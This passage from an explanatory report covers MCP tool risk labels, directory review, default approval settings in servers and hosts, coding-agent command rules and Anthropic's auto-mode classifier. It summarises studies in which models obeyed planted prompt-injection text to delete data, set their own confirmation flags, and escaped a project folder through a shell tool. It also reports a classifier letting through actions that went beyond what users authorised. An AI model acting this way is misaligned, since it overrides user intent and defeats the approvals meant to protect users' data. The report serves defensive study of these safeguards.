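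The companies differ more on sensitive data, for which the protocol has no label. OpenAI forbids plugins from collecting or processing payment card data, protected health information, government identifiers or passwords. Anthropic asks whether a connector handles personal health data and expects developers to handle sensitive data responsibly. OpenAI's rules would therefore exclude a tool that fetches a patient's record, but the same tool could be eligible for Claude's directory as a read-only tool that needs no confirmation.

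Both companies also reject catch-all tools. Anthropic's example is a tool called `api_request` whose `method` parameter decides whether it fetches or deletes data. `manage_files` in SEP-1862 has the same problem. The developer must split such a tool into separate tools for reading and writing, and can't just explain the difference in its description. Anthropic also prefers separate tools for creating, updating and deleting.

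OpenAI requires developers to expose each operation as its own tool, with its own label. Otherwise, a server could offer one tool that lists available operations and another that runs whichever one the model specifies. The reviewer would see only two tools, even though the agent could use hundreds. The rule makes fixed labels more accurate without changing the protocol.

Anthropic accepts tools that let the model write its own query or address path if the tool's description names the service it queries. A reviewer who approves such a tool approves a range of possible calls.

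### Rejections and appeals

In an undated FAQ for developers, Anthropic reports that missing labels cause 30% of rejections, more than any other problem. The FAQ describes an older process in which developers applied through an online form, so the share may have fallen now that the portal flags missing labels before submission. Anthropic doesn't say how many rejections the percentage is based on. The figure covers only missing labels, which software can easily detect, so it doesn't show how often reviewers find false ones.

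Developers on OpenAI's forum complain about the second kind of rejection. In *Clarification needed on rejection feedback*, Hyunje_kim describes submitting an app around December and eventually receiving a notice that "one or more" tools, which it didn't name, had labels that didn't match their behaviour. Hyunje_kim guessed that the problem was a tool that created a session on the company's server but was labelled read-only, and planned to set that label to false.

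ManuelDario received the same notice after a fifth submission and asked about a tool that "creates or retrieves" a checkout link or session with a payment provider. Mark G. advised labelling it read-only, reasoning that it didn't create or change any data. The two tools do much the same thing, but their developers ended up with opposite labels. Hyunje_kim's answer fits the current guidelines better, since they don't allow the read-only label for tools that change outside systems or start stateful jobs.

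The appeal process worked no better for ManuelDario, because OpenAI's mail system blocked the reply to the review address. Mark G. suggested replying in the original thread, but ManuelDario answered that the rejections had come from that same address. By then, ManuelDario had switched every tool to open-world. In both threads, developers were guessing at what the reviewers meant, and a developer who guesses may eventually find a label that passes without learning whether it is right. Two threads can't show how common such problems are, especially since people whose submissions go smoothly have little reason to post.

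### What a passed review can guarantee

Review happens at one moment, but servers keep changing. Kraishan (2026), in *Same Name, Different Server*, surveyed all 21,643 servers in the public MCP registry in August 2026. Of the 8,900 with more than one version, 51.1% had changed their description, software packages or network address between versions, and 40.6% had made at least one "silent" change, in which the content changed but the name or other identifier stayed the same. Most of the servers with silent changes had reworded their descriptions, which is often harmless. More seriously, 370 servers (4.2%) had moved to a different host under the same registry name. Kraishan thinks most of these moves were routine, but a user's software couldn't distinguish a routine move from a takeover.

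Among servers that changed at all, the median time to the first change was less than a day. The registry doesn't record tool definitions, so the census can't show how often a tool's behaviour or risk label changed. It also doesn't cover OpenAI's and Anthropic's directories, which have stricter rules.

OpenAI's rules would stop some of these changes. A published plugin can't move its server to a new host, because OpenAI treats that as a new plugin and reviews it from the start. OpenAI also fetches each server's tool list periodically and compares it with the published one. New tools reach users only after passing automated checks, and a changed tool keeps its old definition until the new one passes. If an author relabels a deletion tool as read-only, the old label should stay in force until then.

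OpenAI stores only a tool's definition, and every call goes to the developer's live server. A developer could rewrite the code behind `list_files` so that it deletes the files it lists, while leaving the tool's name, description and labels unchanged, and comparing definitions would not reveal the change. Anthropic also conducts ongoing reviews and warns users that developers can change their tools at any time, even after verification.

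Automated scans are also unreliable. Chen, An and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking MCP Security*, collected 64,611 distinct MCP servers and got more than half of them running. Existing security scanners rated 96.89% of servers as risky. The researchers checked a sample of the alerts by hand and found that fewer than half were real. Different scanners also gave inconsistent results. A directory that rejected every flagged server would have almost nothing to list, so its staff would have to check alerts individually or ignore most of them. An, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *FlowGuard*, attribute the scanners' errors to their reliance on suspicious wording instead of what a server does when it runs.

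Scanners also miss attacks. *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (2026) tested a Cisco scanner on the tool lists of clean servers and of servers the researchers had tampered with. The scanner flagged 15.9% of the tampered cases and 16.3% of the clean ones, so it did no better than chance. It missed reworded injections and couldn't detect code changes that left the tool list unchanged.

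Another approach, described in *Agent Smith in Action* (2026), is a scanner that looks for dangerous chains of tools within a server and tries to confirm them by running them in a sandbox. The test can fail if the server needs credentials or a network connection that the sandbox lacks, and the scanner doesn't cover chains that span servers.

These studies tested other scanners, and neither OpenAI's nor Anthropic's review pages give error rates for their own. Kraishan's results suggest that such checks are likely to be weak when they depend on how a program behaves. When he checked his scanner's findings by hand, 93% were correct for software packages listed without a fixed version, which the scanner could detect from the text alone. Only 17% were correct for code that might let an attacker run commands, which depends on how the program uses its input. A scanner can also detect from the text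 whether a tool has a label, but checking whether the label is true usually requires working out what the program does.

A human tester can go further by calling a tool and checking the result in the demo account. That should expose a "read-only" tool that deletes records whenever it runs, but probably not one that deletes them only for certain arguments or only after approval. Anthropic says Verified status "isn't a security audit", though an apparently older version of the page, Anthropic's *Connector verification*, described Verified connectors as reviewed "for quality and security".

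Directory rules also apply only to servers listed in the directory. A Claude user who has a server's address can add the server as a custom connector without review by Anthropic. The server's code and the settings of the application that runs the agent then determine whether a dangerous call waits for a person's approval.

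## Default approval settings in servers, applications and frameworks

The server and the host can each require a person to approve a dangerous call. Different developers usually write them, and each can leave this check to the other. In November 2026, Yao and colleagues published a study that used source code to examine how servers and hosts behave under their default settings.

### What servers do before a destructive call

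The official MCP registry pointed to 29,242 repositories (project folders) on the code-sharing site GitHub. The researchers kept the 17,554 that were public, not archived, not copies of other projects, and written in Python, TypeScript or JavaScript. They took the 200 with the most stars, GitHub's measure of popularity, and drew 800 at random from the rest. Their program found 16,711 tools in these 1,000 repositories and flagged 1,995 as possibly destructive. They set aside 100 of the flagged tools, which they had used to develop the program, and drew 366 of the others to read closely.

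Two AI models, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon, separately read each tool's code and classified whether the tool was destructive and what the server did before carrying out a call. A third model, Claude Opus 5.5, settled the cases where their classifications differed. This left 269 destructive tools in five tiers.

| Tier | What the server does by default | Example | Estimated share of destructive tools |
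|---|---|---|---|
| T0 | Acts at once, with no "destructive" label | `delete_file` simply removes the file | 70% |
| T1 | Acts at once, but labels the tool destructive | `delete_contact` with `destructiveHint: true` | 20% |
| T2 | Requires a confirmation that the model can supply itself | A deletion that needs `confirm=true` in the call | 8.9% |
| T3 | Asks the user through elicitation, but acts anyway if the host can't relay the question (fails open) | A tool that treats a host without elicitation as having approved | 0.2% |
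| T4 | Refuses unless a person has answered (fails closed) | A tool that returns an error when it can't ask, or waits for approval on a web page | 0.5% |

An estimated 90% of destructive tools (95% confidence interval: 82% to 95%) are therefore in T0 or T1, where the server never asks for confirmation. The split between the two tiers is much less certain (the interval for T0 alone is 43% to 88%) because it depends heavily on a few repositories. The estimate includes the many destructive tools that the researchers' program missed, none of which required an answer from a person.

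A T2 tool looks safer than it is. The server refuses to delete anything until the call includes `confirm=true`, presumably to make the model check with the user first. But the model can read about the flag in the tool's specification and set it without asking. When the researchers told DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash to delete a note, it set the flag on its first call in 135 of 160 runs. In the prompt injection experiment, 127 of 169 attempted deletions on such a server succeeded when the planted text didn't mention the flag, and 172 of 175 succeeded when it did.

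The models agreed more closely on what a server does before acting than on whether the action is destructive. They chose the same tier for 95% of tools (a kappa of 0.93, compared with 0.70 for destructiveness). Two people rechecked 60 of the tools without seeing the models' answers and chose the same tier for 58. The researchers also altered the confirmation code or labels of 20 tools, left four unchanged, and wrote 30 small servers. Both models put all 54 in the right tier. The weaker part of the estimate is the list of destructive tools, which includes some reversible actions. Removing those would change the shares of T1 and T2 by about four percentage points each among the tools the program had flagged.

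Users can't rely on a server's popularity either. In the 200 most-starred repositories, 43% of the flagged destructive tools had neither a label nor a confirmation, compared with 34% in the rest.

### When a server cannot reach the user

Since the July 2026 revision of MCP, a server that wants to ask the user something no longer keeps the call open while it waits. As Model Context Protocol's *Multi Round-Trip Requests* (2026) explains, it replies to the call with a request for more input. For the `delete_file` example, the core of that reply might be:

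```
{"resultType": "input_required",
 "inputRequests": {
   "confirm_delete": {
     "method": "elicitation/create",
     "params": {"mode": "form",
                "message": "Delete reports/2019/draft.docx?"}}}}
```

The host shows the question to the user, then resends the call with the answer. The answer can be "accept", "decline" or, if the user closed the dialog without choosing, "cancel".

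A server must not send a question to a host that hasn't declared support for elicitation. Hosts have to declare it in each request, so the server can detect in advance when it can't ask. Model Context Protocol's *Elicitation* (2026) requires servers to handle refusals and failed requests, but it doesn't specify whether they should go ahead with the action when no answer is possible.

Yao and colleagues found 168 tools, in 19 of the 1,000 repositories, that by default ask the user before a destructive action. If the host can't relay the question, only 38 of them refuse. Another 30 proceed without approval, and the remaining 100 fall back on a flag that the model can set.

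Harness, which makes software for building and releasing other software, blocks deletions when its server can't request approval, but lets the agent create, update and execute things without it. Harness's documentation page *Approvals and safety* lists Claude Desktop and Windsurf among the hosts where this happens. Blocking only deletions seems too narrow, since an update can overwrite something valuable and a mistaken execution might do more damage than a deletion.

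The database company Couchbase lets every tool run in this situation. According to Couchbase's *Elicitation / Confirmation for Tool Calls*, its list of tools that need confirmation is also empty until whoever runs the server fills it in. The list identifies tools by name, so, like any label on a tool, it doesn't cover the same action done through a different tool. Couchbase warns that if the list contains only `delete_document_by_id`, the server won't request confirmation when the model deletes the same document with a database query.

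AWS, Amazon's cloud business, runs a gateway that passes calls between agents and servers. Its *Use elicitation with your AgentCore gateway* advises server authors to prepare a fallback "such as using default values or skipping the operation". For a question like "Delete this file?", skipping the operation is safe, but a default value is safe only if it means no.

Even a host that supports elicitation may not show the question to anyone. In one AWS code sample, the agent's software receives a request to confirm deleting a file called `important-file` and automatically returns "accept". The sample only illustrates the message format, but a developer who copied it would have a host that declares support for elicitation and approves every deletion without asking anyone.

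### Defaults in 41 hosts

Yao and colleagues also examined 41 popular open-source hosts. Twenty-five are applications, such as coding assistants, chat programs and platforms for automating office work. The other 16 are developer kits, which are libraries programmers use to build their own agents. An AI coding agent traced what happens to an ordinary MCP tool call in a fresh installation of each host. A second agent, from another company, repeated the trace for 20 of the hosts and reached the same result every time.

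| What happens to an ordinary call by default | Hosts |
|---|---|
| The host asks the user (7) | VS Code, Gemini CLI, Zed, Crush, Continue, Jan, Kimi Code CLI |
| The tool's labels decide whether the host asks (1) | Codex CLI |
| An AI classifier decides (1) | Qwen Code |
| No approval step (16 applications) | Cline, Goose, LibreChat, Open WebUI, n8n, Dify, OpenHands, opencode and eight others |
| No approval step (16 developer kits) | OpenAI Agents SDK, LangChain's MCP adapters, LlamaIndex, crewAI, AutoGen, Google ADK, Vercel AI SDK and nine others |

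In total, 32 of the 41 have no approval step by default, including every developer kit.

OpenAI's Codex CLI, a coding agent that runs in a text terminal, is the only host that uses the "destructive" label in a fixed rule for when to ask the user for approval. VS Code considers only the read-only label. Codex CLI runs a tool without asking if its labels mark it as non-destructive and either read-only or closed-world. It asks before running any other tool, including those with no labels.

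Under this rule, the `create_folder` tool described earlier would run without approval because it is labelled additive and closed-world. A `send_email` tool labelled non-destructive would still need approval because it reaches the outside world. The rule therefore covers sending messages, which the protocol's definition of "destructive" leaves out. It doesn't catch false labels, so a deletion tool labelled non-destructive and closed-world would also run without approval.

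The researchers ran Codex CLI and Crush to check their reading of the code. Both showed a dialog before the call reached the server, and cancelling it prevented the deletion. When they ran Codex CLI with no user present, it refused the call because nobody could approve it.

In a developer kit with no approval step, the user's protection depends on the model. In the prompt injection experiment, the choice of kit made little difference. Leaving out DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, which never obeyed the planted text, each of the four kits carried out the unwanted deletion in 105 to 126 of its 240 runs. The choice of model mattered far more:

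| Model | Unwanted deletions in 240 runs |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 215 |
| Qwen3.7-Flash | 153 |
| Mistral Small | 101 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 10 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 0 |

These are all inexpensive models, so the counts don't show how often a leading model would obey such an instruction.

In *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications*, Majeed, Mahmoud and Nadi (2026) collected 1,723 open-source programs that use MCP servers and have at least ten stars. They had an AI model classify each program's code and checked samples by hand. Only 37.2% of the programs contained a step that holds a tool call until the user allows it. More of them, 77.2%, let the user turn servers or tools on and off with a list or switch. This control is set in advance and doesn't limit how often the model can call a tool that is on. A fifth of the programs had neither control.

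Majeed and colleagues illustrate the range of defaults with two chat programs. ChatMCP shows a dialog that the user must answer before any tool runs, while NextChat passes the model's request straight to the tool and logs it.

The 37.2% is close to the nine of 25 applications (36%) in which Yao and colleagues found a prompt or a classifier, but the two studies measured different things. Majeed and colleagues looked for an approval step anywhere in the code, whether or not the default settings use it. They also counted testing tools and other programs that ordinary users never see. They describe the desktop assistant 5ire as asking before each tool call, with options to allow the tool once, always or never, but Yao and colleagues list it as having no approval step by default. The two teams may have read different versions, or 5ire may contain a dialog that a fresh installation doesn't show.

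### Combining the two sides

A server that prompts the user for approval can make up for a host that doesn't, and vice versa. Yao and colleagues describe a database server whose tool for deleting a whole database requests approval through elicitation, but goes ahead if the host can't relay the request. Cline and LibreChat neither relay such requests nor prompt for approval themselves, so the tool deletes the database without anyone's approval. VS Code does both, so its users may have to approve the same deletion twice.

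The researchers paired each of their 269 destructive tools with each host to see how often each outcome occurs, weighting the tools to represent the whole sample. The call runs with no enforced approval in 60.7% of the pairs with the 25 applications, and in 74.9% of pairs when the developer kits are included.

The 60.7% figure is mostly due to the host applications. Sixteen of the 25 never ask the user, and they account for 64% of the pairs. Servers ask the user or refuse to act in only about 3% of all pairs, which lowers the share from 64% to roughly 61%.

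This figure therefore depends heavily on which applications are in the sample. The researchers also read the documentation of seven closed-source applications, including Claude Code, Claude Desktop and Cursor. Adding these lowered the unapproved share from 60.7% to 47.5%, about what one would expect if all seven prompt for approval by default. Each pair also counts equally, however many people use the application or the tool. If most people use applications that prompt for approval, far fewer than half of real destructive calls may go unapproved. But many users turn the prompts off, as Anthropic found among experienced users of Claude Code, and the study records only whether a prompt exists, not whether anyone reads it.

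### Why each side leaves the check to the other

QGIS MCP, a volunteer project that lets agents operate the free mapmaking program QGIS, shows how a server's author can come to drop a confirmation. An early release, listed by QGIS, fixed a fault that had let calls run without confirmation on hosts that lacked elicitation. Later, a user reported having to approve each destructive call twice, once for the host and once for the server. The project then turned off the server's own confirmation by default, though users can turn it back on (release notes, QGIS 2026).

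Yao and colleagues quote the reason from the project's developer notes: "because MCP clients gate destructive tool calls themselves". This is true of VS Code but not of Cline. The server can't tell the two kinds of host apart, so its author must choose one default for both. Turning confirmation on gives users an annoying second prompt in hosts that already ask, while turning it off leaves users of other hosts with no prompt at all.

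A developer kit is only part of somebody else's program, which may run on a company's server at night with no user to ask. The kit's makers therefore leave approval to the developer who builds the application. Seven of the 16 kits offer a dedicated approval option, which is off by default. Five others let developers insert their own check before each call, and the remaining four offer neither. This division of labour is reasonable as long as developers know about it, because servers usually don't ask for approval before doing anything drastic.

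Existing users are another obstacle, because a new approval step can stall agents that used to run unattended. *Vetoable AgentToolPreExecuteEvent and annotation-driven pre-tool confirmation via elicitation*, a proposal for the agent module of the website software Drupal, would let a site ask for confirmation before an agent deletes ten pages, for example. The feature would be off by default so that nothing changes on existing sites. Once switched on, it would by default ask about every tool not labelled read-only. The proposal is on hold until the maintainers approve it.

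Drupal's developers also note that MCP treats confirmation as the host's job. The specification only weakly supports this. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) recommends in one place that applications show confirmation prompts "for operations", and in another that they do so for "sensitive operations", which it doesn't define. It also leaves the design of the user interface entirely to the host. A host's maker can therefore follow the protocol without building an approval step, and a server's author can cite the same text as a reason not to build one either.

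Yao and colleagues propose letting hosts declare that they obtain a person's approval, as they already declare support for elicitation. A server could then ask for approval or refuse only where the host hasn't asked. This would solve the double-prompt problem in QGIS MCP without leaving users of Cline unprotected, though the server would have to rely on the host's declaration being true.

### What safer defaults would cost

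Yao and colleagues used the same pairs to calculate what would happen if everyone changed one default. The table below shows the results for the 25 applications. The last column covers tools that the researchers' program had flagged as possibly destructive but that were not.

| Default | Destructive tool runs unapproved | Server refuses a destructive call | User has to approve a harmless tool |
|---|---|---|---|
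| As observed | 60.7% | 0.7% | 32.5% |
| Every host relays elicitation | 56.7% | 0.0% | 35.2% |
| Every host asks unless the labels mark the tool as safe | 5.4% | 0.7% | 82.6% |
| Every destructive tool refuses unless a person answers | 0.0% | 71.0% | 32.5% |

If every host supported elicitation, the unapproved share would fall by only four percentage points, because most destructive tools never send a question for the host to relay.

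Making every destructive tool fail closed would eliminate unapproved calls but would make most of the tools unusable. In 71% of pairs, the server would block the call because most hosts can't relay its approval request to the user. Some of these calls would be blocked even though the user had already approved them in the host's own dialog.

The third option does much better. Hosts would request approval for every tool except those labelled read-only or non-destructive, including tools with no labels. The remaining 5.4% are destructive tools that carry one of these two labels and whose servers don't request approval either. Some of these labels are probably false, but others, such as a non-destructive label on `send_email`, may be correct under the protocol's definition.

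The 5.4% is also somewhat low because it omits destructive tools that the researchers' program missed. Including them for all 41 hosts raises the share to at least 10.6%. A host could catch more destructive tools by skipping the prompt only for read-only tools, as VS Code does, but it would then also ask about every harmless addition.

Under the third option, users would have to approve 82.6% of the harmless tools in the comparison, up from 32.5%. This may understate the burden on users, because the comparison includes only harmless tools that the program flagged as dangerous, often because of a verb such as "execute" in their names. It leaves out most tools that just list or fetch things, and many of those have no labels.

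For *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, Afsar (2026) drew 400 servers at random from those in the official registry that users install on their own computers through npm, a large catalogue of software packages. He tried to start each one once, without repairing it or supplying passwords, and 195 worked. Of their 2,766 tools, 58.8% had no labels. The figure was 41.5% in a hand-picked set of well-known servers, so studies of popular servers probably overstate how common labelling is. Afsar's 58.8% is also higher than Trofimov and Novikov's figure, even after leaving out the publisher that supplied nearly half of their tools. Part of the difference may come from the type of server, since Afsar's draw represents less than a third of the registry and excludes servers that run remotely.

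Seventy-two servers had labels on every tool, 122 had none, and no server had labels on only some. This suggests that authors usually either adopt labels for the whole project or never think about them, rather than assessing each tool. If every host used the third option, people with a fully labelled server would mostly see prompts for risky actions, while those with an unlabelled server would have to approve every call, even to read a list of file names. Complaints about these extra prompts might persuade more authors to add labels, but might also tempt some to mark everything as read-only.

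A host can also try to reduce prompts by letting an AI model decide which calls need one. Qwen Code does this by default, although its developers built it from Gemini CLI, which prompts the user. Strands Agents, another developer kit, offers a similar classifier as an option. According to Strands Agents' *strands.vended_interventions.hitl.classifier*, the classifier judges calls by a general description of risk that the developer can replace, and by default it uses the same model as the agent. This may be a poor choice, since a model that missed the danger when making a call might miss it again when reviewing it. Yao and colleagues put most of Qwen Code's pairs in a separate category, neither approved nor unapproved, so their study doesn't show how well its classifier works.

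GitLab, a platform on which companies store and build software, avoids much of the problem by assigning its agents' tools to three categories. According to GitLab's *Agent tool governance*, "read" tools only retrieve or display information, "write" tools create or modify something, and "delete" tools remove it. By default, read tools run without approval, while write and delete tools always show a card asking the user to approve or reject the call. Nobody has to decide whether sending a message or overwriting a file is "destructive", because both count as writing. However, users must respond to a prompt for every harmless addition, and an agent can read confidential data unattended, which is one of the three elements of the lethal trifecta.

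In GitLab's feature, which is still in beta, those who manage a group of projects can set each tool to allow, ask or deny. Those who manage a single project can make its rules stricter than the group's but not looser. If the service that looks up the rules keeps failing, the agent gets no tools. GitLab also states that a tool with no rule at any level runs without asking for approval. This is hard to reconcile with the default of asking before every write, unless it refers only to tools that nobody has categorized, which would then run without approval.

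## Command rules in coding agents

GitLab can sort its tools into reading, writing and deleting because each of them does one kind of thing. Coding agents also have a tool that runs shell commands, the typed instructions programmers use to control a computer. This tool can list a folder, run a test, wipe a disk or upload a file to a stranger's server. As with `manage_files`, no single label fits, but developers can't easily split this tool into safe and dangerous parts because the model writes a new command each time.

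Checks on other tools don't cover the shell either. *Ring-0 by Default* (2026) tested whether three coding agents would write a file outside the project folder. With approvals switched off, the file-writing tool in Google's Gemini CLI still checked the location, but its shell tool didn't. The model got outside the folder through the shell in all five runs. Under default settings, Claude Code's approval prompt and Codex CLI's sandbox both stopped the write.

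### Built-in lists

Anthropic wrote a list of read-only commands that Claude Code runs without asking the user. Anthropic publishes many of the entries, including `ls`, `cat`, `grep`, `find` and read-only forms of `git`. Users can't edit the list, but they can add a rule that makes Claude Code ask about a listed command or refuse it. Some listed commands run without a prompt only with certain arguments. For example, Claude Code asks before running `find` with arguments that delete the files it finds. It also asks when it can't fully parse a command.

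OpenAI's Codex CLI relies less on a list. By default, it runs commands in the project folder without asking, inside a sandbox that blocks network access and writing outside that folder, according to OpenAI's guide *Agent approvals & security*. Under a stricter setting, it automatically runs only "known-safe read operations". The guide doesn't list these, but Codex is open source, so anyone can look them up. Gemini CLI is also open source, but Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, is not, so outsiders depend on what its maker publishes.

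The table applies Anthropic's and OpenAI's documentation to six ordinary commands. The Claude Code column is for Manual mode, in which a person answers the prompts.

| Command | What it does | Claude Code | Codex CLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| `cat .env` | Shows a file that often holds passwords | Runs: `cat` is on the list | Runs: reading is allowed |
| `npm test` | Runs the project's tests | Asks | Runs in the sandbox |
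| `rm draft.txt` | Deletes a file | Asks | Runs in the sandbox |
| `find . -name '*.tmp' -delete` | Deletes all temporary files | Asks | Runs in the sandbox |
| `git commit -m "fix"` | Records a new version of the project | Asks | Asks: the sandbox protects the version history |
| `curl https://example.com` | Fetches a web page | Asks | Asks: the network is off |

The two products differ on three of the six commands. Codex runs those three because the sandbox confines any damage to the project, but the agent can still delete work there that exists nowhere else. OpenAI partly addresses this risk by recommending read-only mode for folders that aren't under version control. Neither product asks for approval before running `cat .env`, because reading a file changes nothing, although it gives the agent the passwords in the file.

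### Rules from users and administrators

A Claude Code user can put `Bash(git push *)`, which covers commands that send code to a shared server, under "allow", "ask" or "deny". OpenAI's *Rules* documents a similar format for Codex:

```
prefix_rule(pattern = ["git", "push"], decision = "prompt")
```

In both Codex and Claude Code, the most restrictive matching rule applies. If a company denies every command for Amazon's cloud, an employee can't make an exception for one that only lists files. An "allow" rule lets a command run without a prompt, and in Codex it also lets the command run outside the sandbox. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* gives the example of allowing commands for viewing proposed code changes on GitHub.

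Command rules match text, and Anthropic warns that they are not a security boundary, since the same program can start in more than one way.

Many rules are created when an agent stops to ask for approval. Claude Code and Codex both let the user tell them to stop asking about a command, and then save that choice as a rule. Codex may also suggest a rule when it asks. Rules that people write themselves are meant to pick out safe commands, but they are often very broad. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had manually created a rule allowing some shell commands. It puts the share who allow every command at 5%, and says another 43% allow any program in a language such as Python, which exempts nearly as much from approval.

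The University of Vermont explains that users can't undo a "deny" rule that their organisation's administrators set for Claude Code. They can, however, widen what the sandbox allows commands to read. Claude Code applies "deny" rules before a tool runs, while the operating system enforces the sandbox on a command and every program it starts.

### What 40 products switch on by default

In *HarnessSecurity-Bench* (2026), Zhu, Huang and colleagues examined 40 coding agents, 27 of them open source, for ten security settings, such as command lists, network limits and audit logs. Three AI models and two researchers independently rated all 400 combinations of agent and setting from documentation and, where available, code. The team confirmed that the setting was present in 205 combinations and absent in 83, and couldn't settle the other 112. Of the 205 settings present, 96 were on by default and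 the user had to turn on the other 109.

The ten settings include automatic approval, which removes a protection when it is on. Of the 30 products that have it, 26 leave it off by default. Excluding that setting, 83 of 175 confirmed protections (47%) are off by default. Read-only mode is off by default in 30 of the 31 products that have it, while restrictions on MCP tools are on by default in 22 of 29.

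The researchers couldn't determine 53% of the ratings for closed-source products, which include Cursor, compared with 16% for open-source ones. A company choosing between products may therefore be unable to find out which commands a particular product would stop.

Zhu and colleagues also ran six of the agents, all using the model GLM-5.2, on 23 programming tasks in which they had planted misleading or malicious material. They switched one setting on or off at a time, then measured how many of the attacker's aims the agent carried out and how much of the real task it completed.

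| Setting | Attack checks that succeeded, off → on | Task checks passed, off → on |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic approval | 29.2% → 95.6% | 77.1% → 95.4% |
| Network isolation | 57.1% → 0.8% | 90.9% → 66.4% |
| Read-only mode | 8.3% → 0.8% | 69.8% → 35.8% |
| Command allowlist | 98.1% → 50.0% | 99.2% → 97.7% |
| Command denylist | 41.7% → 1.3% | 94.6% → 99.8% |

Each row comes from only two tasks, with their own attacks, so the table can't show that denylists generally work better than allowlists. A denylist does well when the attacker happens to use a command on it. The averages also combine very different results from different products. With an allowlist on, attack success fell to 23% in Claude Code but only to 80% in Codex CLI.

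Nearly all the work lost to network isolation needed the network, for example to download a software package. The sandbox blocks both necessary downloads and data leaks, so a person has to decide which requests to allow. In the automatic approval tests, a second AI model made those decisions whenever approvals were on, so the first row doesn't show how well people would have made them.

### Approving without reading

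*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) reports how often 203 developers who use coding agents said they approve seven types of action without close review. Of these developers, 64% said they did so often or very often for at least one type. For individual types, the share ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet, outside services or connected tools.

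Developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code were not much more careful about its actions. Of this group, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the rest, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Reviewing the code can't replace reviewing the actions, because a command that leaks a password may leave no trace in the finished code.

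Knowing about the risks didn't seem to make developers more careful either. Among developers who had heard of a security incident or worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. Developers of safety-critical systems also reported approving less carefully than others for six of the seven types. The survey can't show why, but perhaps people who rely heavily on agents both hear about more incidents and face more prompts than they can read.

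Developers who inspected diffs, which show exactly what changed in each file, were less likely to approve four of the seven types, including destructive commands. Wu and colleagues suggest that a diff gives people something concrete to check first.

These are self-reports from people recruited through social media and a paid survey site. The researchers discarded nearly two-thirds of the 583 submissions, many because the respondent finished too quickly. The exact percentages may not hold for developers in general.

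Anthropic found that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans it presents. Most prompts concern harmless commands, so the high approval rate doesn't by itself show carelessness. To test for carelessness, Anthropic had a research vendor run an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. At some point in each session, the vendor replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

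The testers worked in a practice environment with nothing of their own at risk, so developers guarding real data would probably do better. But the decline over a session is hard to dismiss, and it suggests that each unnecessary prompt makes the necessary ones less effective.

### A classifier in place of the person

Anthropic's alternative is auto mode, in which an AI model, rather than the user, reviews risky calls. Since 14 August 2026 it has been the default for new Claude Code sessions on Pro, Max and Team plans, unless the user or an administrator has chosen otherwise.

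According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, tools that can't change anything, edits to files inside the project, and commands that match a user's narrow "allow" rules all skip the classifier's review. Auto mode ignores "allow" rules broad enough to permit almost anything. The classifier reviews most other calls, including shell commands.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed calls. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that they can't sway the classifier toward approval. It also removes the results of earlier calls, which might contain a prompt injection. A quick first check errs on the side of blocking, and a slower second check reviews whatever the first one flagged.

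The default policy has more than twenty rules for what to block, in four groups:

- **Destroying or leaking data**, such as mass-deleting cloud storage or sending internal files outside
- **Weakening security**, such as turning off logs or changing the agent's own permissions
- **Crossing trust boundaries**, such as running code from an unknown source or searching for usable passwords
- **Bypassing review or affecting other people**, such as releasing software to customers or changing shared resources

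The exceptions include installing packages the project already lists, standard login procedures, and pushing code to the session's working branch. Users can print the whole policy and edit it. Anthropic later added "hard denies" for actions the classifier should never approve, even if the user asks, such as sending secrets to an outside service.

Unlike a command list, the policy also takes into account what the user authorised. If someone writes "clean up my branches", the classifier should not treat that as permission to delete a batch of them from the shared server. The same command could be acceptable if the user had named those branches.

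Anthropic published these error rates when it introduced the feature:

| Test set | Error | First check alone | Both checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real calls by Anthropic staff | Harmless call blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real actions that went beyond the request | Dangerous call allowed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data | Dangerous call allowed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second check removes most of the needless blocking but lets more dangerous calls through. The 17% rate comes from only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the call as approved by the user.

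*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026), an independent stress test of auto mode run in April, found far more misses. According to BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, the test used 128 scenarios that varied how much an action would affect and how risky its setting was. Auto mode allowed 115 of 142 actions that went beyond what the user had authorised (81%) and blocked 22 of 111 acceptable ones (20%). It missed some of the unauthorised actions because it doesn't review edits inside the project. Among the 160 actions of a kind the classifier does review, it still missed 70% of the unauthorised ones. Scenarios built to test the limits of permission will produce more errors than ordinary work, but they also test the judgment that Anthropic admits its classifier gets wrong.

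Anthropic has since strengthened the classifier. In the experiment with paid testers, it blocked 89% of the dangerous commands the vendor had shown them. These commands were clearly dangerous, so the result is weak evidence of how it handles the ambiguous cases in which auto mode did badly. Together, the tests suggest that auto mode is better than a tired person at catching obviously dangerous commands, but that it can't reliably determine how far a vague request extends. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

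OpenAI offers a similar feature for Codex. *Auto-review* describes a separate agent that reviews requests to leave the sandbox, while actions inside the sandbox run as before. The agent refuses critical-risk actions, and allows high-risk ones only if the user has authorised them clearly enough and no rule forbids them. If the review fails or times out, the action doesn't run. The default policy is in Codex's public code, and organisations can replace part of it. Users have to turn the feature on.

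In a comparison that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, none of 720 prompt injection attempts succeeded against Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review. An average of 0.09% succeeded against Claude models with no approvals at all, so almost all of the difference came from the models, not the classifiers.

### The PocketOS deletion

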